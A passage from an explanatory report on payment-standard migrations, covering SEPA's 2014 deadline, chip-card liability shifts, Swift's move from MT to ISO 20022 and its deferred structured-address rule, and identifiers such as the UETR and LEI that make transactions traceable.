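The straight-line projection was too pessimistic. The share of credit transfers reached 20 per cent by August 2011, according to CTMfile, up almost 11 points in a year. At that pace the remaining 80 points would have taken about seven and a half years. The rise probably came partly from the prospect of the law the Commission had proposed in December 2010 and partly from governments that had promised to move their own payments. Without the proposal, progress would probably have been slower than 11 points a year but faster than the Commission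 feared.

Direct debits give much stronger support for compulsion. Almost two years after their launch, their share was 0.13 per cent.

### A legal end date

*Regulation (EU) No 260/2012*, adopted on 14 March 2012, required national credit transfers and direct debits in the euro area to meet common requirements by 1 February 2014. The Commission had proposed separate deadlines, with an extra year for direct debits. The ECB also wanted two, in November 2012 and November 2013. Parliament and the member states chose one date for both to keep the change simple for consumers.

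The regulation made ISO 20022 XML compulsory between banks and required the international account number, or IBAN, in place of national ones. Organisations larger than a micro-enterprise also had to use XML when they sent payments to their bank in batches. Any bank that could receive a national transfer had to accept SEPA transfers too, even if it had not joined the scheme, so senders did not have to worry about partners that were not ready. Member states had to set penalties for firms that broke the rules, and banks could not process non-compliant payment orders after the deadline.

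Most of the figures below come from ECB speeches and two ECB reports, the *SEPA Migration Report* (2013) and the *Second SEPA Migration Report* (2013). The November and December 2013 figures come from the ECB's *New statistics show SEPA migration gathers pace in December* (2014). EBA CLEARING (2014), which processes euro payments for banks, reported the ECB's figures for February 2014, and The Global Treasurer's *Achieving the Real Benefits of SEPA* (2014) reported those for January and June 2014.

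| Month | SEPA share of credit transfers | SEPA share of direct debits |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | 9.3% | well below 1% |
| August 2011 | 20% | 0.13% |
| March 2012: regulation adopted | | |
| September 2012 | 30.3% | 1.9% |
| December 2012 | 34.9% | 1.9% |
| September 2013 | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| November 2013 | 64% | 26% |
| December 2013 | 74% | 41% |
| January 2014 | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 1 February 2014: original end date | | |
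| February 2014 | almost 94% | over 80% |
| June 2014 | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| 1 August 2014: extended end date | | |

Adopting the regulation had little immediate effect. Credit transfers gained about 10 percentage points in the thirteen months to September 2012, no more than in the year before. They gained 26 points in the following year and 27 in the four months after that. Direct debits barely moved until the last quarter of 2013, then rose from 7 to 60 per cent in four months. The ECB took the September figures from clearing systems, which leave out payments between two accounts at the same bank, and the November and December figures from national central banks. This change may explain some of the rise in direct debits from 7 to 26 per cent between September and November, but it cannot explain the rise from November to January.

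Governments account for much of the difference in migration between credit transfers and direct debits. They make many payments and could decide to switch without waiting for anyone. In the speech *SEPA migration, innovation and change*, ECB board member Cœuré (2012) credited public authorities with leading the way in Finland, Luxembourg and Slovenia, where the migration of credit transfers was complete by mid-2012. But governments collect little money by direct debit, partly because some citizens do not want the tax office to take money from their accounts.

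Companies also had more work to do for direct debits, which they can collect only with a mandate, the customer's permission to take the money. In some countries companies kept the mandates, and in others the customers' banks did. SEPA gave the job to companies, so those that had relied on banks had to build a system to manage mandates and get the details from the banks. Every collection also had to include data that many national formats did not use, such as a unique mandate reference.

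In its first report, the ECB described a "causality dilemma" in which companies could not test their new software until their banks had finished the channels through which customers send payments, and some banks left that until late. The ECB asked countries where companies already held the mandates to move more than half of their direct debits by the end of September 2013, and the others to move at least a third. By then the euro area had moved less than 7 per cent, and banks in some of the largest markets were not going to deliver their final systems until the last quarter of the year, which left many firms only weeks to test.

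In October 2013 the ECB insisted that the legal requirements had to be met. On 9 January 2014 the Commission proposed six more months, according to The Global Treasurer's *SEPA 2014 and Beyond*, because it had become clear that many payments would otherwise fail. The Council of the European Union (2014) approved the postponement on 18 February, after the original date had passed. The amending regulation therefore applied retroactively from 31 January. More than half of the euro countries used the grace period, though not all for the full six months. The others reported finishing on 1 February.

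The delay probably did little harm to the deadline's credibility because it was announced so late. Companies planning their work in the summer of 2013 had no extension to rely on, and 74 per cent of credit transfers had already moved by the end of December. The extension gave the remaining companies time to finish while banks kept processing their payments. A year's delay announced in early 2013, when under 2 per cent of direct debits had moved, would have been more likely to make companies stop migrating.

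### Complying by conversion

On 1 August 2014 the ECB announced in *Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) reaches major milestone for retail payments* that the migration was complete after 15 years of work, and that more than 2 billion payments a month would use the new formats. The migration indicators counted a payment as migrated even if the customer had sent it in an old format and it was converted to ISO 20022 on the way.

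The ECB found that many companies and public bodies had changed their accounting systems as little as possible, and it expected small firms to use conversion services on a large scale after the deadline. Some public administrations had complied only because their banks converted everything for them. To offer these services legally, a bank had to run them separately from the payment itself and convert each order before formally receiving it. The ECB also warned that conversion could truncate data, making it harder for companies to match payments to invoices.

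Waivers allowed other old practices to continue, most of them until 1 February 2016. In October 2013 seven countries, including Italy and Spain, let companies keep sending batches in national formats, and six let banks convert consumers' old account numbers into IBANs. By August 2014 eight countries allowed each practice, according to The Global Treasurer. EU countries outside the euro had until 31 October 2016 to move their euro payments.

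The common format also had local versions. Banks and countries treated the optional fields differently, and clearing systems differed in how they checked and rejected payments. A company that moved its business from a German bank to a French one would probably still have had to change the way it sent payments. The Global Treasurer called the result a "technical" migration, in which firms had met the deadline with short cuts they then had to repair, and had put off changes that would have saved money, such as merging their accounts in different countries.

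The deadline ended coexistence between banks within about two and a half years of the law's adoption. Before that, four years of voluntary adoption had reached barely a quarter of credit transfers and almost no direct debits. But the deadline did not make firms use the richer data.

### ISO 8583 and the chip card

Tumpel-Gugerell wanted card processing to use ISO 20022 as well, but the 2012 regulation left cards out because the common European standards were not ready. Most card networks kept using ISO 8583, a standard from 1987.

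When a customer pays by card in a shop, the shop's bank sends an ISO 8583 message through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and an approval or refusal usually comes back within seconds. The message starts with a four-digit code for its type, then a bitmap, a row of ones and zeros that shows which numbered fields follow. If the fourth bit is 1, for example, the message contains field 4, the amount. The layout is compact, and a computer can read it quickly.

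Card networks had little to gain from replacing ISO 8583. A card authorisation needs few of the long names, addresses and invoice references that make ISO 20022 useful for company payments. Each network also sets its own version of ISO 8583 and requires its member banks to use it, so those banks can already exchange messages. A new format would have required changes to the systems of thousands of banks and processors, and perhaps to many shop terminals, to return the same approval or refusal.

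The networks could also add new functions without replacing the standard. The most important was support for chip cards. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip produces a different code each time, so a copied code is useless for the next purchase. The messages carried the chip's data in field 55, and the cards and terminals followed EMV, a shared specification that Europay, Mastercard and Visa had developed.

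In 2010 Tumpel-Gugerell mentioned that a liability shift, which changes who pays for fraud, had been an incentive in the move to EMV, and she wanted one for online card payments too. The card networks introduced a liability shift for counterfeit cards in the United States on 1 October 2015. Until then, the bank that had issued a card generally bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit of it in a shop. From that date, the loss moved to the shop's side if the genuine card had a chip that the shop's terminal could not read. If neither side had adopted the chip, the issuing bank still paid.

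This rule gave each side a reason to respond to the other's progress. A bank that issued chip cards could pass counterfeit losses to shops with old terminals, so every new chip card made it more expensive for those shops to keep their old terminals. The US rule worked more like a charge that grew as the other side adopted chip technology, unlike the fixed charge for staying on the old format in the ten-bank example, which affected every bank from the start.

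In September 2015, before the change, Visa counted about 160 million of its chip cards in the United States and about 400,000 shops that accepted them. By the end of 2017 it counted about 480 million cards and 2.7 million shops, nearly 60 per cent of all US shops. The rule was not the only cause of this growth. A large theft of card data from the retailer Target in late 2013 had already pushed banks and shops towards chips, and banks had issued many of the cards before the rule took effect.

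Roughly two fifths of US shops had still not changed more than two years later, and many had little reason to hurry. A café selling cheap lunches might expect to lose $40 a year to counterfeit cards, so it would not rush to spend several hundred dollars on a terminal. No rule required shops to change, and the network still accepted their magnetic-stripe payments. Petrol stations faced much higher costs because they had to replace the card readers in their pumps. The networks originally gave them until October 2017, then postponed the deadline to October 2020 and later to April 2021.

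## Moving cross-border payments to ISO 20022, 2018 to 2026

When members of the Swift cooperative chose ISO 20022 for cross-border payments in 2018, the only possible deadline was one that Swift set for its own network. The euro countries could end their old payment formats by law, but no parliament has authority over a payment from Kenya to Canada. Swift planned to open the network to the new messages in November 2021, carry both formats for four years, and stop taking MT payment instructions in November 2025. It postponed the start twice but kept the end date.

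### Who asked for the delays

Banks asked for the first delay. Finextra reported in 2020 that Swift had moved the start to the end of 2022 after hearing from its members, who were worried about the risk and scale of the change and had other very large projects under way. Paula Roels of Deutsche Bank said some banks were cutting back the services they would move just to manage the first step. Petia Niederländer of Erste Group thought the 2021 date was especially hard on smaller banks. Swift, which was also designing a new generation of central services, said a later start would spare its customers "short-lived investments".

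The second delay started at the European Central Bank. Swift's own part had been ready since August 2022, and banks could already choose to exchange ISO 20022 messages. But on 20 October, a month before the planned start, the ECB postponed T2, its new ISO 20022 system for settling large euro payments between banks, from 21 November 2022 to 20 March 2023. According to the ECB's *Eurosystem reschedules start of renewed wholesale payment system* (2022), users needed more time to finish testing in a stable environment. Arthur Cox's *Launch of new TARGET system postponed to 20 March 2023* (2022) quotes the ECB as admitting that most users would have been ready. The others had lost time partly because the test environment was unavailable for a while and the first software had faults.

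The Paypers reported that an "overwhelming majority" of Swift's members then asked it to start on the ECB's new date, 20 March 2023. Large European banks were changing largely the same software for both migrations, and probably did not want to do it twice in four months. Swift agreed and called the date definitive.

The two delays shortened the coexistence period from four years to two years and eight months. Banks could use the extra time to prepare, but the delays gave them no reason to think that Swift would keep MT for longer.

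### Three systems that switched in a day

Every T2 participant changed to the new messages on the system's start date, with no coexistence period, and the British and American equivalents did the same. CHAPS, the Bank of England's system for large sterling payments, changed on 19 June 2023, according to the Bank of England's *ISO 20022*. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large dollar payments, followed on 14 July 2025. The Fed retired its own format and replaced every message that day, according to PYMNTS's *FRFS Completes Implementation of ISO 20022 for Fedwire Funds Service*.

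| System | Planned date | Actual date | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 (euro) | 21 November 2022 | 20 March 2023 | some users had not finished testing |
| CHAPS (sterling) | April 2023 | 19 June 2023 | T2's new date was too close |
| Fedwire (dollar) | March 2025 | 14 July 2025 | customers were not ready |

The Fed announced its delay in February 2025, a month before the planned date. FXC Intelligence's *Is the industry ready for the ISO 20022 switch?* (2025) attributes the delay to insufficient customer readiness and requests from the industry.

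The CHAPS delay began with testing problems in the ECB's T2 system, which led the ECB to move its own date. The National Audit Office's *The Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement system renewal programme* (2025) found that the new date fell so close to the planned CHAPS date that banks would have had to manage too much change at once. The Bank replanned, and the ECB's change added about £23 million to the cost of the programme, a complete rebuild of the Bank's settlement system. That was about two fifths of the £56 million by which the programme exceeded its 2020 budget of £375 million. The Bank is recovering the money from the system's users over 20 years, so British payment firms will be paying into the 2040s.

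Swift's members wanted to share a date with T2, while the Bank of England wanted a different one. Sharing the date added little risk for Swift's members because on 20 March 2023 Swift only opened a period in which banks could go on sending MT. CHAPS participants had to change completely, and a bank that got it wrong could not have made large sterling payments the next morning.

Switching everyone on a single date saves them the cost of running two formats and avoids losing data in conversion between them. But the system can move only when nearly all its users are ready, so the slowest set the date. A central bank can cope with that because it operates the system, knows every participant and can make them all rehearse. Swift connects more than 11,500 organisations in over 200 countries and territories, and many of those countries' own payment systems still used the older MT format. It is hard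 to imagine all those organisations being ready on the same day.

### Two formats at once

Swift ran the two formats on parallel services, FIN for MT and FINplus for ISO 20022, and from March 2023 a bank could send a payment on either. Every bank had to be able to receive the new messages, but not necessarily to process them. For banks whose systems read only MT, a service called in-flow translation delivered an MT copy with the original. A sender could therefore switch without checking whether its partners had switched too, much as the telex-like layout had allowed in 1977.

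Many banks began receiving the new messages before they sent their own, which gave their operations staff time to adjust, according to Trade Treasury Payments' summary of lessons that BAFT, an association of international banks, collected from its members. BAFT also warned that running two formats side by side could truncate data or put it in the wrong field.

Suppose Marlow pays Brandt for thirty invoices at once. A pacs.008 has a separate element for each invoice number, but an MT 103 puts them all in field 70, which holds four lines of 35 characters. If each invoice number has ten characters, three fit on a line and twelve fit in the field, so truncation drops the other eighteen from the MT copy.

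That matters little if the bank reading the copy is the last in the chain and also keeps the original, but it matters a lot if the bank is in the middle. Suppose Northfield and Handelsbank have both moved to ISO 20022, but the bank between them has not. The middle bank's payment system reads the MT copy, books the payment, and builds its outgoing message from what it has stored. Handelsbank then receives only twelve invoice numbers, and someone at Brandt has to write to Marlow to ask about the rest. Two of the three banks have paid for the new format, but the payment arrives with no more detail than the old one allowed. Swift built a central platform, the Transaction Manager, partly to fix this by keeping a full copy of each payment and restoring what an intermediary had dropped.

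One bank using the old format could remove the benefit for the whole payment, so the share of messages in the new format overstated the share of payments that benefited. A payment through one intermediary takes two messages, and a payment through two takes three. If 35 per cent of messages are in ISO 20022, and each bank's choice is independent of the others', only 12 per cent of two-message payments and 4 per cent of three-message payments use it throughout. If 97 per cent of messages are in ISO 20022, the figures are 94 and 91 per cent. The real figures for early 2025 were probably higher than 12 and 4 per cent, because the large banks that act as intermediaries were more likely than most to have adopted the new format.

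A payment that crossed a border in the new format also lost its structured data if it then entered a domestic payment system that had not moved to ISO 20022. At the end of 2024, 31 per cent of the payment systems that run on Swift had moved, though these carried 74 per cent of the traffic, according to Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* (2025). The Payments Market Practice Group, which advises banks on using payment standards, told them in *Managing the End-of-Coexistence* (2025) to map their payment routes and look for the points where structured data was lost.

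### Late senders after November 2025

On 22 November 2025 Swift began refusing five kinds of MT instruction, most of which bundled several payments into one message. It still accepted the common ones, such as the MT 103, and converted them to ISO 20022 before delivery.

| Sender uses | Receiver reads | Until 22 November 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 20022 | ISO 20022 | delivered as sent | delivered as sent |
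| ISO 20022 | only MT | MT copy added, free | MT copy added, for a charge |
| MT | either | delivered as MT | converted to ISO 20022, for a charge |

Messages could be converted only if they passed extra checks. The Payments Market Practice Group listed the usual reasons for failure, including errors as small as a slash at the wrong end of an account number or a repeated code in field 70. Swift rejected some faulty messages on entry. It accepted others but later aborted them and notified the sender. The group estimated that 1 per cent of messages would fail even in the best case.

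Swift automatically enrolled late senders in message conversion and charged them for it from January 2026. A year earlier, it had announced that the charges were "designed to encourage migration" and might rise. The converted messages also contained no more data than the MT originals.

In 2002, securities firms that were late to migrate kept exchanging old messages in a closed group, so every member still needed the old software. In 2025, Swift converted late senders' messages in transit, so banks that had migrated no longer had to process MT 103s from banks that had not. More of the burden of migrating late therefore fell on the late sender.

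Customers and banks commonly use a message called the MT 101 to ask another bank to make a payment from an account they hold there. Swift had planned to replace it with an ISO 20022 message called pain.001 but, after consulting its members, left the MT 101 in service without a firm end date.

### What the adoption curve shows

Swift measured adoption as the share of cross-border payment instructions that banks sent in ISO 20022. The figures below come from Swift, except those for August 2024 and February 2025, which come from FXC Intelligence. *Momentum builds as industry advances ISO 20022 adoption* (Swift, 2025) gives the June figure, *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (Swift, 2025) gives the first figure after the deadline, and a statement by Swift (2026) gives the last.

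| Date | Share of instructions in ISO 20022 |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023: coexistence starts | |
| August 2024 | 26% |
| December 2024 | 32.9% |
| February 2025 | 35% |
| June 2025 | over 40% |
| 22 November 2025: coexistence ends | |
| 24 November 2025 | 97% |
| August 2026 | over 98% |

The first two years look like the earlier migrations that had no binding date. Between August 2024 and February 2025 the ISO 20022 share rose by one and a half points a month. At that pace, banks would have sent the last MT instruction in the autumn of 2028. Translation had made it safe for any bank to move, but almost two thirds of the traffic had not moved, much as the ten-bank example suggests.

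Swift had aimed for a 40 per cent share by the end of March 2025, but in late June it reported only that the share had passed 40 per cent. The share then rose by more than 50 percentage points in five months. The charges cannot have directly caused this rise because they began in January 2026, although banks knew they were coming.

Swift's traffic is concentrated, so the ISO 20022 share of payment instructions can jump when a few dozen large banks start sending in the new format. Swift expected its 175 largest senders, about 1.5 per cent of the organisations it connects, to account for 86 per cent of payment instructions, according to FXC Intelligence. But these senders cannot explain the whole jump. Even if all 175 had moved completely by 24 November, the other senders would have had to move at least 11 of the remaining 14 percentage points to bring the total to 97 per cent. Swift had published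 no forecast for that group.

The curve also shows when banks started sending ISO 20022 messages, not when they did the work to prepare. A bank that finished its software in 2024 gained little by using it before its partners could use the data, and had good reason to keep the format its staff knew. The jump therefore probably overstates how much of the work banks left until the last minute.

Banks also faced other deadlines for adopting ISO 20022. From July 2025, every bank that sent payments through Fedwire had to produce ISO 20022 messages, which left it with less work to do for its cross-border payments. According to Swift's customer FAQ, *ISO 20022*, 40 per cent of cross-border payments have at least one domestic leg in the new format.

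Still, the same pattern has now appeared three times, with securities messages in 2002, euro payments in 2013 and cross-border payments in 2025, so most firms probably wait for a deadline they believe in. The three cases are much weaker evidence on whether a deadline would work alone, because latecomers also faced the threat of rejection or charges each time and, in the two Swift cases, had a temporary way to carry on.

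### New format, old address

A payment can be in ISO 20022 and still contain little that a computer can use. These are two ways to write Marlow's address in a pacs.008, abridged:

```
Unstructured
<PstlAdr>
  <AdrLine>9 CUBA STREET</AdrLine>
  <AdrLine>LEEDS GB</AdrLine>
</PstlAdr>

Hybrid
<PstlAdr>
  <TwnNm>Leeds</TwnNm>
  <Ctry>GB</Ctry>
  <AdrLine>9 Cuba Street</AdrLine>
</PstlAdr>
```

The first is the MT address with tags around it. It counts towards the 98 per cent, but it sets off the same false alarm over "Cuba" as the MT 103. The second, available to banks since November 2025, leaves the street as free text but puts the town and country in their own elements. A fully structured address, like the one in the first pacs.008 example, also separates the street name from the building number.

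In 2023 Swift's members agreed to stop using unstructured postal addresses. From 14 November 2026, the network was to reject any cross-border payment that did not have a town and country in the right fields for everyone named in it. Banks could still identify themselves by their BIC alone.

Few senders were getting ready. Swift's *ISO 20022 milestone for November 2026* (2026) reported in March that about 65 per cent of payment messages still contained unstructured addresses. In April, 61.2 per cent had an unstructured address for the payer and 62.9 per cent for the payee, according to *Cross-Border Payments Face Key SWIFT Deadline* (Ritchie, 2026). By July, these shares had fallen to 58.3 and 59.3 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *ISO 20022's Next Phase Stalled by Corporate Data Gaps* (2026).

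Part of the explanation is that the sending bank and its customer have to split addresses into separate fields, while the benefit goes to the banks that receive and forward the payment. An official at Diamond Trust Bank in Kenya told Swift that its compliance staff were seeing up to 50 per cent fewer alerts on incoming payments because of the richer data in them. That is one bank's figure in a promotional article, but it is plausible that richer data reduces alerts. Ritchie reports industry estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of payments set off a sanctions alert that a person has to review.

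Much of the data was also held outside the banks. Northfield knows its own customer Marlow's address, or can ask for it, but it knows Brandt's only because Marlow supplied it, perhaps from an accounting system in which someone typed it as one line years ago. The July figures fit this, with 36.9 per cent of payers' addresses structured or hybrid, against 27 per cent of payees'. (The remaining messages presumably had no postal address.) Surath Sengupta of Lloyds told Ritchie that many companies had most of the information they needed, but stored it inconsistently across several systems. Marianna Polykrati, treasurer of the fish-farming company Avramar, said that many companies were still waiting for their banks to send them the technical specifications.

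The press most often quoted a survey by RedCompass Labs, a consultancy that sells help with payment migrations. It covered 308 senior payments professionals in Europe and North America, and Payment Expert's *Banks warned not to slow ISO 20022 preparations following delay* (2026) reports the results. Forty-four per cent of the banks were not on track for the November deadline. One in five banks with more than $250 billion in assets called the deadline unrealistic, compared with one in twenty smaller banks. The banks were spending about $20 million each on average, and the larger ones more than $30 million.

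RedCompass had an interest in making banks nervous, but Swift's own traffic figures were no more reassuring than the RedCompass survey. On average, the respondents' banks held only 32 per cent of their customers' addresses in unstructured form, yet about 61 per cent of payments on Swift had an unstructured payer's address. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it suggests that some banks held structured addresses and lost the structure when they sent payments. Consistent with this, 60 per cent of respondents reported gaps in the core systems that would have to handle the new fields.

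Pratiksha Pathak, who runs the payments practice at RedCompass, blamed the banks' unreadiness on years of treating the migration as a change of format. This was partly excusable, because Swift's 2025 deadline was about the format, and a bank could meet it by putting its old address lines between new tags.

### The deadline that moved

In the March announcement, Swift committed to the November date. It said it could not develop a contingency solution this time because address information had to come from wherever the payment started. Swift could convert a late sender's MT 103 because the message already held the necessary information, arranged differently, but it cannot supply a payee's country that nobody recorded.

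This is less clear-cut than Swift suggested. Many unstructured addresses include the town and country, as Marlow's does, and software could find them in most cases. But a payee in "Birmingham" may be in England or Alabama, and a wrong guess would put a false country in the field that sanctions filters are meant to rely on. Swift, or the bank that used Swift's guess, would then be responsible for the error.

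On 27 August 2026, eleven weeks before the deadline, Swift deferred the structured address requirement. It said that large parts of the industry in all regions could not meet it, and that several communities had formally asked both Swift and their domestic payment systems for more time. RedCompass Labs' *Swift delays ISO 20022 structured address deadline* (2026) attributes the requests to large community banks and domestic payment systems.

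About 65 domestic systems had no plan to require structured addresses by November. These systems would have accepted a payment with a free-text address, but the payment would then have failed when it was sent abroad. Swift expected this problem to affect mainly smaller banks and emerging markets.

Swift held to its deadline in 2025 but not in 2026, and readiness alone does not explain the difference. Five months before the first deadline, just over 40 per cent of instructions were in ISO 20022, and 97 per cent were by the end. Four months before the second, 37 per cent of payers' addresses were in an acceptable form, but Swift could have expected another late rush.

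Payments that missed the earlier deadline could be converted, but those that missed the 2026 deadline would be rejected. Swift's 2025 figures imply about 4.5 million instructions a day. If the 2026 rush had been as successful as the previous one, 3 per cent of payments, or about 135,000 a day, would have failed. If the slow progress from April to July had continued, Swift would have had to reject more than half of all payments. A network operator can keep a promise to reject non-compliant messages only when there are few of them or when they can be handled another way.

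Swift's usual means of pressure were also weaker. It can charge or reject its members, but Marlow's accounts department is not a member. A bank could pass the threat on to its customers, but annoyed customers might move to a bank with laxer checks.

The delay spread to other systems the same day. The Federal Reserve moved its November 2026 Fedwire release, which would also have removed unstructured addresses, to November 2027. It did so to stay aligned with other large payment systems, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fedwire® Funds Service's November 2026 release rescheduled to November 2027* (2026). The Bank of England also postponed its whole November release, arguing in *Delay to the November 2026 RTGS standards release* (2026) that trying to separate the address rule from the other changes so late would have created risks. Swift also deferred all its payments changes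 together, but it moved the securities and trade changes to early 2027 because some of them supported faster settlement of share trades.

Deadlines for other richer-data requirements were slipping independently. In July 2026 the Bank of England dropped its plan to make structured invoice data compulsory in CHAPS from November, and set no new date. Swift had already postponed until November 2027 its requirement that banks send all payment cancellations through its new central process.

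The banks that had prepared on time now had extra work. RedCompass Labs warned that any bank that had tightened its checks for November had to loosen them again, or it would reject valid payments from partners still using the old address lines. It advised these banks to keep the rules but count the messages that broke them instead of blocking those messages. This is a small example of early adopters bearing the burden of a transition, which Farrell and Saloner described in general terms.

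The delay also benefited the banks that had been counting on one. Pathak told Ritchie that laggards were still hoping for a postponement, but said, "They're not moving the deadline." Swift had moved it three weeks before the article, part of the September issue of *Global Finance*, went online on 17 September.

Swift promised an update by December 2026, but no new date was public by 5 December. The Bank of England expected a twelve-month delay, subject to confirmation. Cross River, an American bank that makes payments for technology companies, already gave a date for Fedwire in its documentation. Its *Wires postal address update (November 22, 2027)* tells clients to replace three free-text address lines with separate fields for street, city and country, and notes that the bank is waiting for the Fed to confirm the date. Until then, the bank accepts either form.

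## How finance made its transactions traceable, 2009 to 2026

An investigator following a payment or a share order has to know which records at which firms belong together. A richer message format does not identify those records, and banks made two of the most useful improvements by adding fields to the old MT messages.

### The payer missing from the MT 202

Northfield has two ways to send Marlow's 12,500 euros through other banks. It can send an MT 103 along the chain of correspondents to Handelsbank Kassel. Every bank on the way sees who is paying whom, but Handelsbank is the last to hear of the payment. Or Northfield can send the MT 103 straight to Handelsbank, so that Brandt gets its money sooner, and separately tell its correspondent to move the funds. Bankers call this second instruction a cover payment.

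Until 2009 banks sent the cover as an MT 202. They used the same message to pay each other interest or settle currency trades, so it named only banks:

```
:20:NB090316-0072
:21:NB090316-0071
:32A:090316EUR12500,
:52D:NORTHFIELD BANK
LONDON
:58D:HANDELSBANK KASSEL
KASSEL
```

The correspondent could see only that Northfield was paying Handelsbank. Field 21 gives the reference of the MT 103, but the correspondent had never received that message. The correspondent's sanctions filter would have let the payment through no matter who the customers were.

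Some banks went further and deliberately removed names. In January 2009 Lloyds TSB accepted a $350 million penalty from the US Justice Department. According to Finextra's *BIS releases new cover payments guidelines*, court documents showed that the bank had deleted customers' names, bank names and addresses so that payments would get past American filters. The MT 202 format had no fields for customers' details, so a bank using it for cover payments left them out without having to delete anything.

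The Basel Committee of bank supervisors set out what cover messages had to contain in *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009), and American regulators endorsed it. Swift responded with a new message, the MT 202 COV, which went live in November 2009, as Finextra's *Working group issues guidance on new message standard for cover payments* had announced. It is an MT 202 with a second part, copied from the MT 103, that must identify the ordering customer (field 50a) and the beneficiary (field 59a). Northfield's correspondent could now screen Marlow and Brandt itself.

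The new format depends on the sending bank choosing the right message type. If Northfield sends a plain MT 202 for a customer's payment, the correspondent cannot tell from the message that a customer is involved. The format made honest banks' payments transparent and gave supervisors a clear rule to enforce against the others.

### One reference for the whole payment

With the MT 202 COV, every bank could see the customers' names, but each still filed the payment under its own reference. If Brandt complained that its money had not arrived, Northfield had to ask its correspondent, which looked up the payment under its own reference and asked the next bank.

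The unique end-to-end transaction reference (UETR) replaced that chain of references with a single one that every bank passes on unchanged. The first bank's software creates it as a random 36-character string. Banks need no central registry to prevent duplicates, because the chance of any duplicate among two billion payments is less than one in a billion billion.

Swift introduced the UETR in 2017 for members of gpi, a service whose banks promised faster payments and let each other track them. More than 150 banks had signed up by early 2018, and gpi carried about 10 per cent of Swift's cross-border payment traffic, according to FF News. Swift made the UETR compulsory for all users from 18 November 2018 in MT 103, MT 202 and MT 205 messages and their variants.

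Swift's *MT Standards Release 2018 is bigger and has more impact* makes the message header that holds the UETR compulsory and requires a bank to create a UETR when it starts a payment or receives one without a UETR. An MT 202 COV must have the same UETR as the customer payment it covers. This shared UETR linked the two halves of a cover payment, which field 21 had never done for intermediary banks.

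This was a small job compared with changing a format. A bank had to store one more field and copy it to the next message, without understanding anything new about the payment or asking its customers for data. The switch needed no coexistence period, because a bank could receive a reference it did not use without harm. Once the header was compulsory, Swift's network could reject a message that lacked it.

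A reference can link a payment's records only if someone supplies them. Swift opened a basic version of its payment Tracker to banks outside gpi in 2019, but the last bank could still receive a payment and report nothing further. In *Universal payment confirmations*, Swift therefore told banks that received an MT 103 to confirm, by the end of 2020, when they had credited the payee.

Tracking showed that many payments were faster than their reputation suggested. Even before the 2018 rule, nearly half of gpi payments finished within 30 minutes, though banks that had volunteered for a speed service were probably quicker than the rest. In 2022 the Bank for International Settlements published an analysis of gpi data that put the median under two hours, ranging from under five minutes on the fastest routes to more than two days on the slowest. Most of the long delays, which customers had often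 blamed on the chain of intermediaries, came after the payment had reached the payee's own bank, where currency controls, short opening hours and batch processing held it up. Nobody could have learned this from one bank's records, however detailed.

### A number for every company

A UETR identifies a payment but not the companies behind it. One bank may record a company as "Marlow Tools Ltd" and another as "Marlow Tools (UK) Limited", while a third has a different customer in Ohio with nearly the same name. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks and regulators struggled to add up what its hundreds of subsidiaries owed, partly because every firm had its own codes for them.

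The G20 governments responded with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that ISO standardised in 2012. The first four characters show which organisation issued the code, and the last two are check digits that catch most typing errors. The other characters have no meaning, so a company keeps its code when it changes its name or moves. Anyone can look up a code in a free public database to find the company's registered name and address and, if it has reported them, its parent companies.

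Few companies wanted an LEI for its own sake, because it carries an annual fee and mainly benefits the banks and regulators trying to identify the company. Demand came from reporting rules, first for American swaps in 2012 and then for European derivatives in 2014. By the end of 2016 the system had issued just under half a million codes.

The EU's revised trading rules then took effect on 3 January 2018. They barred investment firms from trading for any company that was eligible for an LEI but did not have one, a rule known in the industry as "no LEI, no trade". The number of LEIs roughly doubled in 2017, with a rush in the last months, and reached about 1.3 million by the end of 2018. As with the payment deadlines, the regulator relaxed its position slightly. Two weeks before the rules took effect, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gave firms six months in which they could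 trade for a client without an LEI if they first applied for one on its behalf.

The total had reached about 2.7 million by the end of 2024, a small fraction of the world's companies. A firm like Marlow that never trades securities or derivatives may well not have a code. Many holders also stop paying for renewal, and their details in the database then go out of date, though a lapsed code still identifies the same company.

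### Two reports of the same trade

The European derivatives rules that helped spread the LEI are a good test of shared identifiers because they require two firms to describe the same event. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Since February 2014, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) has required both parties to a derivative to report it, each to a private database called a trade repository.

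The repositories first try to pair the two reports and then compare them field by field. Pairing depends on the unique trade identifier, or UTI, a reference both parties are supposed to use. Suppose Northfield and Handelsbank agree an interest-rate swap on 10 million euros. If Northfield reports it under its own trade number and Handelsbank uses the trading platform's, the repositories will have two trades, each missing one side, and a supervisor adding them up could count 20 million.

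The results were poor in the first years. In response to a freedom of information request, ESMA told Risk.net that only 40 per cent of reported swaps were properly matched. *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* said this was better than some in the market had feared but still cast doubt on the value of two-sided reporting.

Having only one party report a trade, as American swap rules generally do, is reasonable because it halves the work and avoids failed matches, which take up time at both firms. Requiring two reports helps supervisors find errors, since a disagreement shows that something needs checking, whereas a single wrong report looks like a correct one. But this helps little when six trades in ten fail to match, because a supervisor cannot tell a misreported billion from a badly formatted date. Two-sided reporting therefore became useful only as the identifiers improved.

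In April 2024 the EU replaced the reporting rules with EMIR Refit, which raised the number of fields from 129 to 203 and required ISO 20022 XML. It also settled who creates the UTI in each kind of trade and when that party must send it to the other. A-Team Insight reports that the repositories initially rejected about 20 per cent of submissions at field level, and between 1 and 2.5 per cent after a year of repairs. Discrepancies between the two sides' reports initially stood at 33.91 per cent. This figure uses a different measure from the earlier 40 per cent, so comparing the two does not show how much matching had improved.

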